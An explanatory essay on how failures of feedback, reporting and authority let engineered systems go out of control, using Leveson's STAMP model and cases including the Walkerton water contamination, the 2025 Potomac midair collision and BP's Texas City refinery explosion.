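# How failures of feedback, reporting and authority let engineered systems go out of control

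## The safety control structure and what it needs to work

A safety control structure is the hierarchy of people, organisations, rules and devices that keeps a dangerous technology within limits. Chemical plants, airlines, hospitals and town water supplies all have one. At the bottom, a person or device acts directly on the machinery. Above that are managers, then regulators, then the legislature that writes the law. Having such a structure on paper does little to guarantee safety. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India had gauges, alarms, a refrigeration unit, a gas scrubber, a flare tower and a programme of safety audits, but none of them stopped it from releasing a cloud of poisonous gas in 1984.

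Much of the vocabulary for studying these structures comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control and presents an accident model called STAMP, for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. In this model, an accident is a failure to enforce a limit on how a system behaves, and a broken part is only one possible cause.

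### One operator and one tank

Suppose a tank can hold 10,000 litres of a toxic liquid. A pipe fills it at 500 litres a minute through a valve, which an operator in a control room opens and closes while watching a gauge. Leveson defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, which in this case means injury to people near the tank. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. Here, the hazard is the tank overflowing. An overflow may hurt nobody if the area is empty, but the designers cannot choose who will be walking past, so they try to prevent the overflow itself. A safety constraint is a limit on the system's behaviour that must hold to avoid losses. For this system, the constraint is that the tank must never receive more liquid than it can hold.

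The operator is the controller, which can be any person, organization or device that watches a process and acts on it to keep it within limits. Closing the valve is a control action. The gauge reading is feedback, meaning information the controller receives about the actual state of the process. The process model is what the controller believes about the process, including how full the tank is, how fast it is filling, and what will happen when the valve closes. A thermostat also has a very small process model, consisting of the current temperature, the desired temperature and perhaps a rule or two about how heating changes the temperature.

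These pieces form a loop. The level moves the gauge, the gauge changes the operator's belief, the belief leads to an action, and the action changes the level. Most of the trouble starts because the operator responds to the believed level rather than the actual one. An operator with a wrong process model may open the valve on a full tank, fail to close it, close it too late, or stop draining the tank too soon. Leveson classifies inadequate control actions like these as unsafe, missing, mistimed, or of the wrong duration.

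Some protections work without a feedback loop. An overflow pipe that leads to a catch basin protects the floor whether or not anyone knows the liquid level. Engineers call this a passive control, and it is attractive because so little can go wrong with it. An active control requires someone or something to detect the condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond, all before the loss occurs. Bad information can defeat an active control at any of those steps, and nearly all the controls that managers and regulators exercise are active.

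### The four conditions for control

Leveson takes from systems theory four conditions for controlling a process. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of it, and be able to observe its state. Removing these conditions one at a time from the tank example shows that each is necessary.

Suppose first that the operator lacks the right goal. The shift manager has told him to fill the tank as fast as possible and has set no upper limit. He can see the level, he understands how the tank behaves, and the valve works. He watches the liquid reach the rim but has no instruction to stop filling.

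The operator may also know the limit but have no power to act. The valve may have jammed, or the plant's rules may require a signature from a supervisor who is at lunch before anyone interrupts a delivery. In either case the operator knows exactly what is about to happen and cannot stop it, though only the jammed valve would appear in a list of broken equipment.

An operator without a sound model can be harder to recognise, because he has a goal, a working valve and an accurate gauge. He believes that the pipe delivers 50 litres a minute, as it did before the plant fitted a larger pump. When the gauge shows 5,000 litres, he concludes that he has 100 minutes left, but he has only ten. Without observation, even a correct understanding of the tank becomes outdated. If the gauge is disconnected, the operator can calculate the level for a while from the starting volume and the time elapsed, but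 a leak, a change of pressure or a second open pipe will make the calculation wrong without his knowing.

These conditions apply to controllers at every level. A refinery manager needs a model of how well the staff maintain the safety equipment, how much training the workforce has had, and how closely people follow the rules. The chief executive of the refinery's parent company needs a less detailed model that covers all the company's sites. Neither can build this model from direct observation alone, so both depend on what other people measure and report.

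### Why late information may be no information

When the tank is half full, it contains 5,000 litres, and with the valve open at 500 litres a minute it will overflow in 10 minutes. If the operator has no gauge, he might rely on a written report of the level that takes 30 minutes to reach him. The report that the tank is half full was accurate half an hour earlier, but by the time he reads it, the tank has been overflowing for 20 minutes and 10,000 litres have spilled onto the floor.

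The arithmetic can be made general. Let *C* be the capacity of the tank, *q* the rate of flow, and *D* the total delay, from the moment of measurement to the moment when the valve is actually shut. While the controller waits, a further *q* × *D* litres flow in. He must therefore act when the reading reaches

*C* − *q* × *D*

and no later. If the gauge reading is up to two minutes old, the operator needs one minute to decide and the valve takes one minute to close, then *D* is 4 minutes, and he must order the valve shut at 8,000 litres. With a delay of 30 minutes the formula gives 10,000 − 15,000, or minus 5,000 litres. There is no such level. However cautious the operator is, and however low he sets his threshold, the report cannot protect a tank that fills at this rate.

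Leveson distinguishes delays by where in the loop they arise. An actuator, the device that carries out a command, may respond late, the process itself may take time to change, or a sensor may take readings only at intervals. The remedy depends on where the delay arises. One remedy is to shorten the delay. Another is to slow the process. From half full, for example, a flow below about 167 litres a minute would leave the 30 minutes the report takes. A third is to act on a prediction instead of waiting for a report, for instance by closing the valve after eight minutes. In organisations, the usual remedy is to hand the decision to someone nearer the process, who gets the information sooner.

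Faster feedback is often less accurate. Staff at a public water supply can measure the chlorine remaining in the water to learn quickly whether contamination is likely. Laboratory analysis of water samples is more accurate but takes longer. A sensible water authority uses both, so that it can limit the harm early and later establish what happened.

Higher up the control structure, regulators may take years to write or revise a standard, and the technology keeps changing in the meantime. Parts of one structure can also change at different speeds. When two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, the fighters had new jam-resistant radios whose transmissions the helicopters' older radios could not receive. The fighters could also communicate in an older mode, but the instructions on when to use it did not list the Black Hawks among the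 aircraft that needed it.

### From the control room to the legislature

The tank operator is part of a process that somebody else controls. A plant manager gives him procedures and receives his logs. The company gives the manager a safety policy and a budget, and a regulator gives the company rules. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and needs reports back to know whether those constraints hold. Leveson draws this structure as two hierarchies side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it.

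The legislature is at the top of the development hierarchy. It passes laws and gets feedback through government reports, hearings, lobbying and news of accidents. The next level consists of regulators, industry associations, unions, insurers and courts. They turn laws into regulations, standards, certification requirements and penalties, and they receive certification documents, notices of changes and occasional whistleblower complaints. Company management turns these requirements into a safety policy, company standards and resources. Project managers apply those to one product and send back risk assessments, incident reports and progress reports. Below them, designers give safety constraints and test requirements to the people who build and check the product, and receive test results in return. In manufacturing, work procedures are passed down, and feedback comes up through inspections and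 audits.

The operations hierarchy has the same legislature and the same kinds of regulator and company management at the top as the other hierarchy, but the levels below them differ. Operations managers issue work instructions and receive problem reports, audit reports and requests for changes. Under them are the human operators, who may control the machinery directly or through a computer. At the bottom, actuators move the physical process and sensors measure it. The loop around the tank is the lowest of many control loops in the hierarchy, and the others have much the same structure.

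The two hierarchies must also exchange information. Developers must tell the operating side what conditions they assumed and what procedures keep the system safe under those conditions, and operators must report to the developers how the system behaves in use. The safety analysis for early heart pacemakers, for example, assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, that assumption no longer held, even though the device had not changed.

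A flaw on the development side can also destroy a system before its operators can save it. In April 1999 the American satellite Milstar, which had cost about 800 million dollars, ended up in a useless orbit because someone had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 in a file that the rocket's software used. Several groups were responsible for testing the software. Each believed that another group was testing it with the actual flight file, but nobody was. In Leveson's terms, the groups had a wrong process model of their own testing.

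In a safety control structure, a higher level may prescribe every step, or it may set objectives and leave the method open, as long as it can find out whether the lower level meets them. Leveson does not consider government regulation strictly necessary. She would prefer companies to take responsibility for safety, since they directly control design and operation, with government stepping in where they cannot or will not.

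### When feedback is corrupted

Controllers can get bad information even when every control and feedback channel is in place. Feedback is corrupted when the actual state of a process could have been measured at the time but the controller did not learn it, for one of four reasons. The information may have been absent, because nobody collected it or it never reached the controller. It may have been misleading, because it indicated a state other than the real one. It may have been filtered, meaning that part of it was lost on the way and the rest gave a milder or vaguer picture. Or it may have been discounted, meaning that the controller received it but gave it too little weight.

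This fourfold definition differs from Leveson's. She lists feedback that the designers never provided, flaws in the channel, delays and inadequate instruments. She treats a controller's mishandling of the feedback that arrives as a separate fault in updating the process model. Leveson emphasizes feedback because, according to a principle from systems theory, "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

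A real tank overflow, which Leveson reconstructs from a company's accident report, contained all four. The control room operator sent a command to open a valve and start the flow, but the flow meter showed no flow. A second operator went out to the tank, found the manual valves open, saw no flow either, and left for a problem in another part of the plant. The control room operator commanded the valve to close, and his panel showed it closed, but liquid was still running into the tank. The display was misleading because the valve had no position sensor, and the panel showed only that a signal to close had been sent.

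An alarm that should have sounded at 7.5 feet was out of order. The operator did not know this and took its silence as a further sign that the level was low. Twelve minutes after he had left the valve shut, a higher alarm did sound, at about 8.5 feet. He acknowledged it, turned it off and attended to an important alarm from elsewhere. The tank overflowed a few minutes later and the spill injured several workers. He had discounted the one correct signal he received, but with good reason, because this alarm went off for trivial causes about once a month and had never meant serious trouble. A gas detector near the tank gave the last warning. Its scale stopped at 25 parts per million, far below the real concentration, so the instrument filtered out the size of the leak and the control room learned only that there was one. The evacuation horn sounded 31 minutes after the gas alarm.

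The company's report concluded that the operator should have had enough evidence that the tank was filling. Leveson objects that most of his evidence suggested it was not, and that investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the signal that mattered. The company's investigators suggested, for example, that he could have called up a graph of recent readings. Leveson borrows the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's distinction between data that are available somewhere in the system and data that a busy person can actually observe. The graph was available, but the operator never saw it, so it would be wrong to say that he discounted it.

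Corrupted feedback differs from component failure, although the two can coincide. The silent 7.5-foot alarm was a broken component that also corrupted the operator's information. The valve display corrupted feedback while working exactly as designed. A pump that stops while its warning light comes on has failed without corrupting feedback. The clearest example of corrupted feedback without component failure is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When it lowered its legs during the descent, the leg sensors produced a brief signal, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as proof of landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the legs, the software and the engines had all performed as specified.

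An operator can allow for uncertainty in a reading if he knows how large it is. If he knows that the tank gauge is accurate only to within 300 litres, he can stop filling 300 litres early. An operator who trusts a corrupted reading sees no need for such a margin. The effect of absent feedback also depends on whether the operator knows it is absent. One who knows that he has no gauge can refuse to fill the tank, but one who mistakes a dead alarm for a low level has no reason to refuse.

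### Two rival accounts of accidents

STAMP is an alternative to older ways of explaining accidents. The best known of these is probably the "Swiss cheese" model, which the psychologist James Reason proposed in 1990. In this model, each defence against an accident is a slice of cheese with holes in it. Some holes are active failures, which are slips and unsafe acts by people at the time. Others are latent conditions, which are weaknesses that may have existed in a defence for a long time. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

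Reason's picture conveys better than its rivals that a defence can be worthless long before anyone needs it. The faulty alarm on the real tank is an example. The instrument behind it had worked erratically for a year and a half, and a repair two weeks before the spill had evidently failed. The picture also explains why adding layers is appealing, and why the benefit is limited. Suppose a plant has four barriers, each out of action one day in ten. If they fail independently, all four are down together on one day in 10,000. If a single cause, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, disables all four at once, the figure moves back towards one in ten.

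*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) argues that the Swiss cheese model is the old chain of failure events drawn differently, with each event leading directly to the next. Leveson also objects that the model emphasizes human error and seems to leave no room for design errors. She is an opponent of the model, and part of her criticism seems too harsh. The summary by Erik Hollnagel that she quotes and disputes gives latent conditions a full part in the explanation, alongside the unsafe acts of individuals. Her objection about design is stronger. Every part of the Mars Polar Lander did what its specification required, so it is hard to say where the hole was.

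Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, was much more pessimistic in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some technologies have both interactive complexity, which means that small failures combine in ways nobody planned or can readily understand, and tight coupling, which means that a disturbance spreads from one part to the next before anyone can step in. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they will happen eventually, however good the management. Extra safety devices may make matters worse, because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies altogether, which neither Reason's model nor STAMP naturally implies.

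Leveson and colleagues agree that complexity and coupling matter and call Perrow's identification of them a substantial contribution, but they reject his claim that accidents are inevitable in systems with both. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous combinations of the two, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years and commercial aviation was remarkably safe. Mining, which he placed fairly low, has always killed people. He had conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred the properties of some systems from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. Leveson and colleagues' main point is that engineers choose how tightly to couple a design. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

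The argument from good safety records is weaker than it looks, at least when the feared event is very rare. Leveson and colleagues themselves note that Scott Sagan's history of near-misses with nuclear weapons can be read as evidence of robust defences or of luck. But the point about design does weaken Perrow's classification of whole industries. The rest of his thesis can be restated in terms of the four conditions. Interactive complexity means that no controller has an adequate process model, and tight coupling means that the delay in the control loop is longer than the time left before the loss. If both are true of a particular design, better reporting will not make it safe. Finding out whether they are true requires examining that design.

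STAMP covers accidents in which nothing broke, and it has investigators examine management as well as operators. An analyst who has found the open valve must also ask why the operator lacked a position sensor, why safety repairs in that plant waited three months on average, and what the managers knew about these problems. The analysis does not stop at a "root cause". The model also allows for change, including the slow drift of practice towards the limits of safe operation, which a diagram of fixed barriers does not capture well.

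The most obvious complaint against STAMP is that its breadth makes it laborious. The investigation of the Black Hawk shootdown identified 130 factors, and an analyst who follows Leveson has to place such factors at the right levels of the structure and explain how they relate. Leveson reports that the methods built on the model (CAST for analysing past accidents, STPA for identifying hazards in advance) have proved easier to use and more effective than the older techniques. Her report draws on experience, but it is not an independent test, because she developed the model.

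The other complaint is that the result depends on the analyst's judgement about where the control structure ends, who is responsible for which constraints, and which missing report mattered. Leveson grants that the importance of events, and the explanations for them, are often subjective, and claims only that the model helps to separate facts from interpretation. In her own analysis of the Milstar loss, she warns that some details of the control structure may be wrong because the official report did not give them. Also, if an accident is by definition a failure to enforce a safety constraint, then no accident could count as evidence against STAMP. The model is best used to find out what to ask about an accident. Only the evidence from a given case can settle whether a particular missing signal or powerless inspector made the difference.

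## Feedback that is missing, removed or sent to no one

In May 2000, bacteria from cattle manure got into the drinking water of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in southern Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) traces the failure from a shallow well up to the provincial Cabinet. At nearly every level, the people in charge believed something false about the water, and the report that would have corrected them did not exist, went to someone else or had no effect.

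### The well and its operators

Walkerton had three wells. Well 5 was the vulnerable one because it drew all its water from between 5 and 8 metres below the surface, through heavily fractured rock that let surface water in quickly. Between 8 and 12 May, 134 millimetres of rain helped carry bacteria from manure on a nearby farm into the well. The farmer had followed accepted practice. The most dangerous bacterium was *E. coli* O157:H7, which can cause kidney failure, especially in small children and the elderly.

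The safety constraint was that live bacteria must not reach the taps, and the operators enforced it with chlorine. Bacteria and other organic matter use up chlorine, so a fall in the chlorine residual, the amount left after treatment, is a quick sign of contamination. Provincial guidelines called for a residual of 0.5 milligrams per litre after 15 minutes of contact. The Walkerton operators habitually added too little chlorine, but O'Connor thought the contamination that May was so heavy that even the dose needed in normal conditions would have failed. Since no fixed dose could be relied on, a person or a device had to notice that the residual had gone and shut off the well.

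O'Connor concluded that a continuous monitor would have prevented the outbreak. He assumed that it would have had an alarm and probably an automatic shut-off, because nobody staffed the well around the clock and the other wells could supply the town. Well 5 had no such monitor and relied on a daily manual reading. On 13 and 14 May the foreman, Frank Koebel, visited the well, took no reading and wrote an invented figure on the operating sheet. Nobody took a reading on 15 May either. Employees had been inventing readings on most days for more than 20 years. A real reading would have come too late to prevent the outbreak, but would very probably have made it much smaller.

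The operators believed that the untreated water was safe. They often drank it at the wells, and some residents complained when they could taste chlorine. Measuring the chlorine residual must therefore have seemed a formality to the operators, so they skipped the test that could have shown them they were wrong. They apparently weren't afraid of failing it, but the effect on everybody above them was much the same as if they had cheated for that reason, because the operating sheets no longer had any connection with the water.

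### The manager and the health unit

On 15 May an employee took water samples for laboratory testing and, as was common there, put false locations on the bottles. The tests take at least 24 hours. On 17 May a private company, A&L Canada Laboratories, telephoned and faxed Stan Koebel, the utility's general manager and Frank's brother, to report that the samples were heavily contaminated with *E. coli*.

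By then Well 5 had been off for almost two days, and residents had probably been drinking contaminated water since about 12 May. The result came too late to keep bacteria out of the pipes, but people could still have stopped drinking the water. That required a boil water advisory, and the Medical Officer of Health, the doctor in charge of the local health unit, was responsible for deciding whether to issue one.

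Koebel did not pass the results on. The health unit, which was investigating a wave of bloody diarrhoea, telephoned him twice on 19 May and twice on 20 May, and after each call believed that the water was safe. O'Connor found that Koebel was also hiding that he had run Well 7 for days without a chlorinator, though that well was not the source of the contamination. After the first call Koebel began flushing the pipes and adding large amounts of chlorine, and the next day he reported the new chlorine residuals, which reassured the health unit. The residuals really had risen, but they reflected the new treatment, not the condition of the water people had drunk earlier in the week.

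The health unit suspected food because doctors knew this infection as "the hamburger disease", the staff knew of no North American outbreak from treated water, and people outside Walkerton were also falling ill. The laboratory's fax would have corrected this mistake. The unit issued the advisory on 21 May, after a hospital laboratory had confirmed the strain, and it learned of the results from the 15 May samples only on 23 May. O'Connor estimated that an advisory on 19 May would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, though probably none of the deaths.

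Robert McKay, an employee of the utility, bypassed his manager by telephoning the environment ministry's emergency line anonymously on 20 May. He reported that water samples had failed, but he knew only about samples from a construction site in the town. The ministry's staff followed up by calling that same manager, Stan Koebel, who led them to believe that there were no other bad results.

### The commissioners and the ministry

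The commissioners who oversaw the utility also thought the water was safe. They dealt mainly with the utility's finances and left the rest to Stan Koebel. In May 1998 they did receive a copy of a ministry inspection report that described *E. coli* in a significant number of treated water samples and stressed the need for an adequate chlorine residual. They accepted Koebel's word that he would fix the problems and never checked whether he had.

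The local public health inspector read the same report and filed it, assuming that the ministry would follow up. The ministry told the utility to correct the faults, but it had not scheduled another inspection when the outbreak came more than two years later.

Ministry inspectors treated Well 5 as a secure source in 1991, 1995 and 1998, although the ministry's own files had identified it as vulnerable since the late 1970s. In 1994 the province amended its guidelines to call for continuous monitoring at wells of this kind, but the ministry had no programme for reviewing old approvals. It also did not instruct inspectors to check a water source's history or examine the operating records thoroughly. O'Connor thought a proper examination of the daily sheets would have exposed the invented readings.

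Budget cuts explain only part of this. By 1998–99, the ministry had lost more than 200 million dollars from its budget and over 30 per cent of its staff, and O'Connor concluded that the cuts made it less likely that the ministry would discover either problem. But two of the three inspections took place before the deepest cuts, which began in 1996. More inspections of the same kind could easily have missed the same problems, because the inspectors had no instructions to look in the right place.

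### How reporting by laboratories stayed voluntary

Koebel's silence would have done far less harm if the laboratory had reported the unsafe results directly to the authorities. Under the provincial guidelines, laboratories were to tell the ministry about unsafe results, and the ministry was to tell the Medical Officer of Health. The laboratory, A&L, did not know about this procedure and told only its client.

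The province had never made reporting a legal duty. O'Connor considered a guideline acceptable as long as government laboratories did all the routine testing. But private laboratories began doing some of this testing in 1993, and in 1996 the province stopped testing municipal water altogether to save money. The private laboratories needed no licence, and the government did not inspect them. The ministry wrote a document advising towns to put a notification clause in their laboratory contracts, but sent it only to towns that asked, and there is no evidence that Walkerton's utility did. The province had therefore stopped using the laboratories it could count on to report, without legally requiring the private ones to do so.

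The ministry learned that some private laboratories were not reporting bad results, and in 1997 the Minister of Health wrote to the Minister of the Environment to ask for legislation or assurances. The Minister of the Environment declined to propose legislation and pointed to the existing guideline. The government was trying to reduce regulation at the time. According to evidence at the inquiry, a new reporting rule would probably have been "a non-starter" then, though the government passed one after the outbreak.

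For about four years, no one noticed any outbreak caused by the missing rule. An invented example helps to explain why. Suppose a town gets a dangerous test result once in 20 years, and its water manager handles it properly nine times out of ten. A direct report from the laboratory to the health authorities would then matter once in 200 years. Without the rule, a government has about a 98 per cent chance of seeing no harm in that town over four years, while keeping and enforcing the rule costs money every year. Across a hundred such towns, the rule would matter about once every two years. A province can therefore learn about the danger sooner than a town can, especially if it counts missing reports instead of waiting for people to fall ill, but Ontario had no programme for counting them.

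Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* describes how organisations tend to move money from safety measures to performance as they come to feel safer. A safety measure that works produces long periods without accidents, which then look like evidence that the measure is unnecessary.

*Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004), which uses Ontario's public water system as a worked example, argues that systems often move into a high-risk state without any particular decision to do so. Walkerton fits this only in part. Nobody decided that laboratories should keep bad results from the health authorities, but in February 1996 the Cabinet decided to cut the ministry's budget, after numerous warnings of increased risk to human health and without an assessment of those risks. O'Connor heard evidence that the people responsible believed the risks were manageable,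 but they did not ask for an assessment, which might have corrected that belief.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

At Walkerton the vital facts were mostly unmeasured or hidden, whereas official databases had been recording the danger of a midair collision near Washington for years. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on both aircraft died. Homendy, the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates such accidents, presented its analysis to Congress. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) lists several databases that contained evidence of the risk.

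The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Airplanes landing on runway 33 descended across it. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would have been about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal descent path, and closer if it flew farther out over the water. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not designed the routes to keep helicopters clear of airplanes, although some Army pilots believed that the route altitudes did so. Safety depended on helicopter pilots seeing and avoiding the airplanes. That night the helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the tower that he had the jet in sight, and the controller relied on his answer. The flight recorders indicate that the helicopter crew did not know a collision was coming.

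The people who could have moved the route or changed how helicopters used it had a great deal of evidence to draw on.

| Record | What it contained | Who held it | What did not happen before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated risk reports (ARIA) | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, about 390 times a month from October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control | Reviewers did not track the encounters as a measure of collision risk |
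| Radar tracks (PDARS) | On two helicopter routes, 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, of which 348 were within 500 feet, from January 2018 to February 2025 | The same organization | Nobody there used the tracks to count close encounters |
| Cockpit collision warnings picked up by ground receivers | About 15 a month within ten nautical miles of the airport, from April 2023 to March 2025 | A data-sharing programme of the FAA and the industry (ASIAS) | The programme did not actively monitor them |
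| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters, from February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and the same programme | FAA staff reviewing the automated reports did not normally look for them |

The 390 encounters a month in the first row add up to roughly 15,200 over 39 months. The automated system also generated 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. Homendy attributes this to subjective reviews that concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule. Pilots were allowed to fly close to an airplane they could see, so a dangerous encounter could pass this kind of review.

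The data-sharing programme had little data from the area near the runway where the helicopter route passed beneath descending airplanes. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the programme had identified some risk near two bridges from cockpit warnings that tell airline pilots to climb or descend. But the equipment suppresses those warnings below 900 feet, because at low altitude they would often be false alarms. A milder alert still works there, but about half the commercial aircraft using the airport did not have their equipment set to save it for safety analysis.

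PSA Airlines examined its own pilots' reports, but had no access to the FAA's radar data and received figures from the shared programme three to six months late. It found no increased risk of collision with helicopters. The Army did not take part in the programme or ask the FAA for data. Defense Department policy required the Army to monitor flight data for safety, but the requirement was unfunded, so the Army used its Black Hawks' data only for maintenance. It also had no near-miss reports from the area, because its pilots rarely used the reporting systems. A helicopter could set off a collision alarm in an airliner, but if the helicopter had no collision-warning equipment, its crew might never find out, and the FAA had no established procedure for telling them.

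Evidence of the danger was available to these organisations before the accident, although hindsight makes it more obvious. The monthly total of encounters was not enough for an analyst in 2023 to work out how likely a collision was. Passing within a mile sideways and 400 feet vertically can be the ordinary result of pilots seeing each other and staying clear, and the FAA had no standard definition of "too close". But the radar tracks also showed where encounters clustered, and one cluster was at the accident site. Anyone with the helicopter chart and the runway's descent path could have calculated the 75 feet without incident data. An FAA order required an annual review of the chart, but the agency could produce no record of one.

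Some of the tower's controllers had understood the problem years earlier. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The agency refused, saying the term applied to movements on the surface of an airport.

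### The difference between data and feedback

Data become feedback when they reach someone who can change the process and who understands what they mean for its safety. The same record can therefore be feedback for one controller but not for another. The laboratory's fax was feedback for Stan Koebel, who could treat the water. The Medical Officer of Health could have warned the town but never received the fax. Tower controllers used radar positions to direct aircraft from moment to moment, while the officials responsible for Route 4 had years of the same positions stored but did not examine them for this danger.

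People who receive the information must also understand it and have the authority to act on it. Walkerton's commissioners had the 1998 inspection report and authority over the utility, but knew too little about water safety to question their manager's assurances. The controllers in the working group understood the danger but could not change the chart.

One case offers a little evidence that delivering feedback can make a difference by itself. Homendy mentions a helicopter operator that learned its aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners near Reagan National and changed its procedures to reduce them. Others had already collected the information the operator acted on. Nobody measured how much the change helped.

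The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly notify everyone involved in a near-collision. The definition would make the records easier to interpret, and the notices would get the information to pilots and operators who can respond. None of these changes would have given the tower's controllers any say over Route 4.

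## Measures that look good while the danger grows

At Walkerton and at Reagan National Airport, important information never reached the people who could have used it. A controller can also receive a number on time, in a regular report, and still draw the wrong conclusion about safety from it. This can happen in three different ways, which people often confuse.

Suppose the operator of the toxic liquid tank has an accurate thermometer and treats a low temperature as a sign that the tank is not too full. The reading is true, but temperature is the wrong quantity. Now suppose he has an accurate level gauge, and his manager pays him a bonus whenever it reads below 7,000 litres at noon. He may game the measure by draining some liquid at 11:55 and pumping it back at 12:05. Every noon reading is then true, but it no longer shows how full the tank is for the rest of the day. Or he may falsify the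 measure, as the Walkerton operators did with their chlorine readings, by ignoring the gauge and writing 6,500 litres in the log.

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities put pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

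Goodhart's law describes gaming. The noon reading was a fair guide to the tank until the bonus gave the operator a reason to manipulate it. Temperature was never a guide to the level, with or without a bonus, so the law does not explain that mistake. It explains some falsification, because targets often give people a reason to falsify, but people also do it for other reasons, as at Walkerton. Telling these failures apart matters in practice because an honest workforce can still measure the wrong thing.

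### Low injury rates at Texas City

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was the third largest in the United States. On 23 March 2005, after a maintenance shutdown, its staff restarted a unit that made ingredients for petrol. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without drawing any off. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight forced open the relief valves below. It then filled a drum and shot out of the drum's vent stack, which was a 1950s design. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers, which BP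 had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

Before the restart, managers knew that the tower's level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve were malfunctioning, but nobody had repaired them. The start-up procedure was out of date, and operators had come to believe they could alter it. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 to 8.

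BP's managers watched the recordable injury rate more closely than any other safety figure. This rate is the yearly number of work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time employees. BP's version also included deaths, but counted each one as a single injury. In 2003 and 2004 the rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme, in which safety made up 10 per cent of the bonus and cost made up 50 per cent.

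In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told the head of the company's refining and marketing business that the refinery's injury rate was the "best ever". A ruptured pipe had caused a $30 million fire at the refinery in March, and a contractor had fallen to his death in May. In September, hot water and steam fatally burned two more workers. On 17 March 2005, six days before the refinery explosion, the head of the refinery told his supervisors that safety performance that year "may be the best ever".

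The rate had no obvious errors, but it measured personal safety, which covers slips, falls, strained backs and vehicle accidents. The explosion was a failure of process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment. After the disaster BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel found in its 2007 report that BP had improved personal safety at its five American refineries and had mistaken that improvement for evidence about process safety.

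The mistake was common. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required companies to record injuries, so every refinery could compare its injury rate with others, but the industry had no agreed measure of process safety. OSHA also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. A refinery with a low rate was therefore less likely to get an inspection that might have identified the hazards the rate didn't measure.

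### What the surveys and audits had already told BP

BP had reason to distrust the injury rate well before 2005. In 2000 it had three serious incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, and the company and the British safety regulator concluded that preventing major accidents needed separate attention. At Texas City, an internal study in 2002 contained serious concerns about "the potential for a major site incident", citing more than 80 releases of flammable hydrocarbons in two years. It also rated personal safety as excellent. A follow-up the same year linked the refinery's poor condition to a 41 per cent fall in maintenance spending between 1992 and 1999.

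In 2003, a maintenance review scored the part of the refinery where the explosion later happened below the acceptable minimum on 22 of 24 counts. In late 2004 the Telos Group, a consultancy, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. The consultants reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". The refinery's business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, listed as a key risk that someone would be killed at the site in the next 12 to 18 months.

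BP's refining executives saw the main results of the Telos survey in February 2005. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a BP vice president said the executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that a misleading number affected a decision. The improved injury rates also led managers to discount better information they already had.

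None of these warnings mentioned the tower that overflowed, and the managers did not entirely ignore them. Maintenance spending rose by 33 per cent in 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase went on breakdowns. The managers also expanded a programme in which staff watched each other work. It produced 48,000 observations in 2004 but did not usually cover process safety. Managers believed that unsafe acts caused most injuries, and they focused on preventing the kind of accident included in the injury rate.

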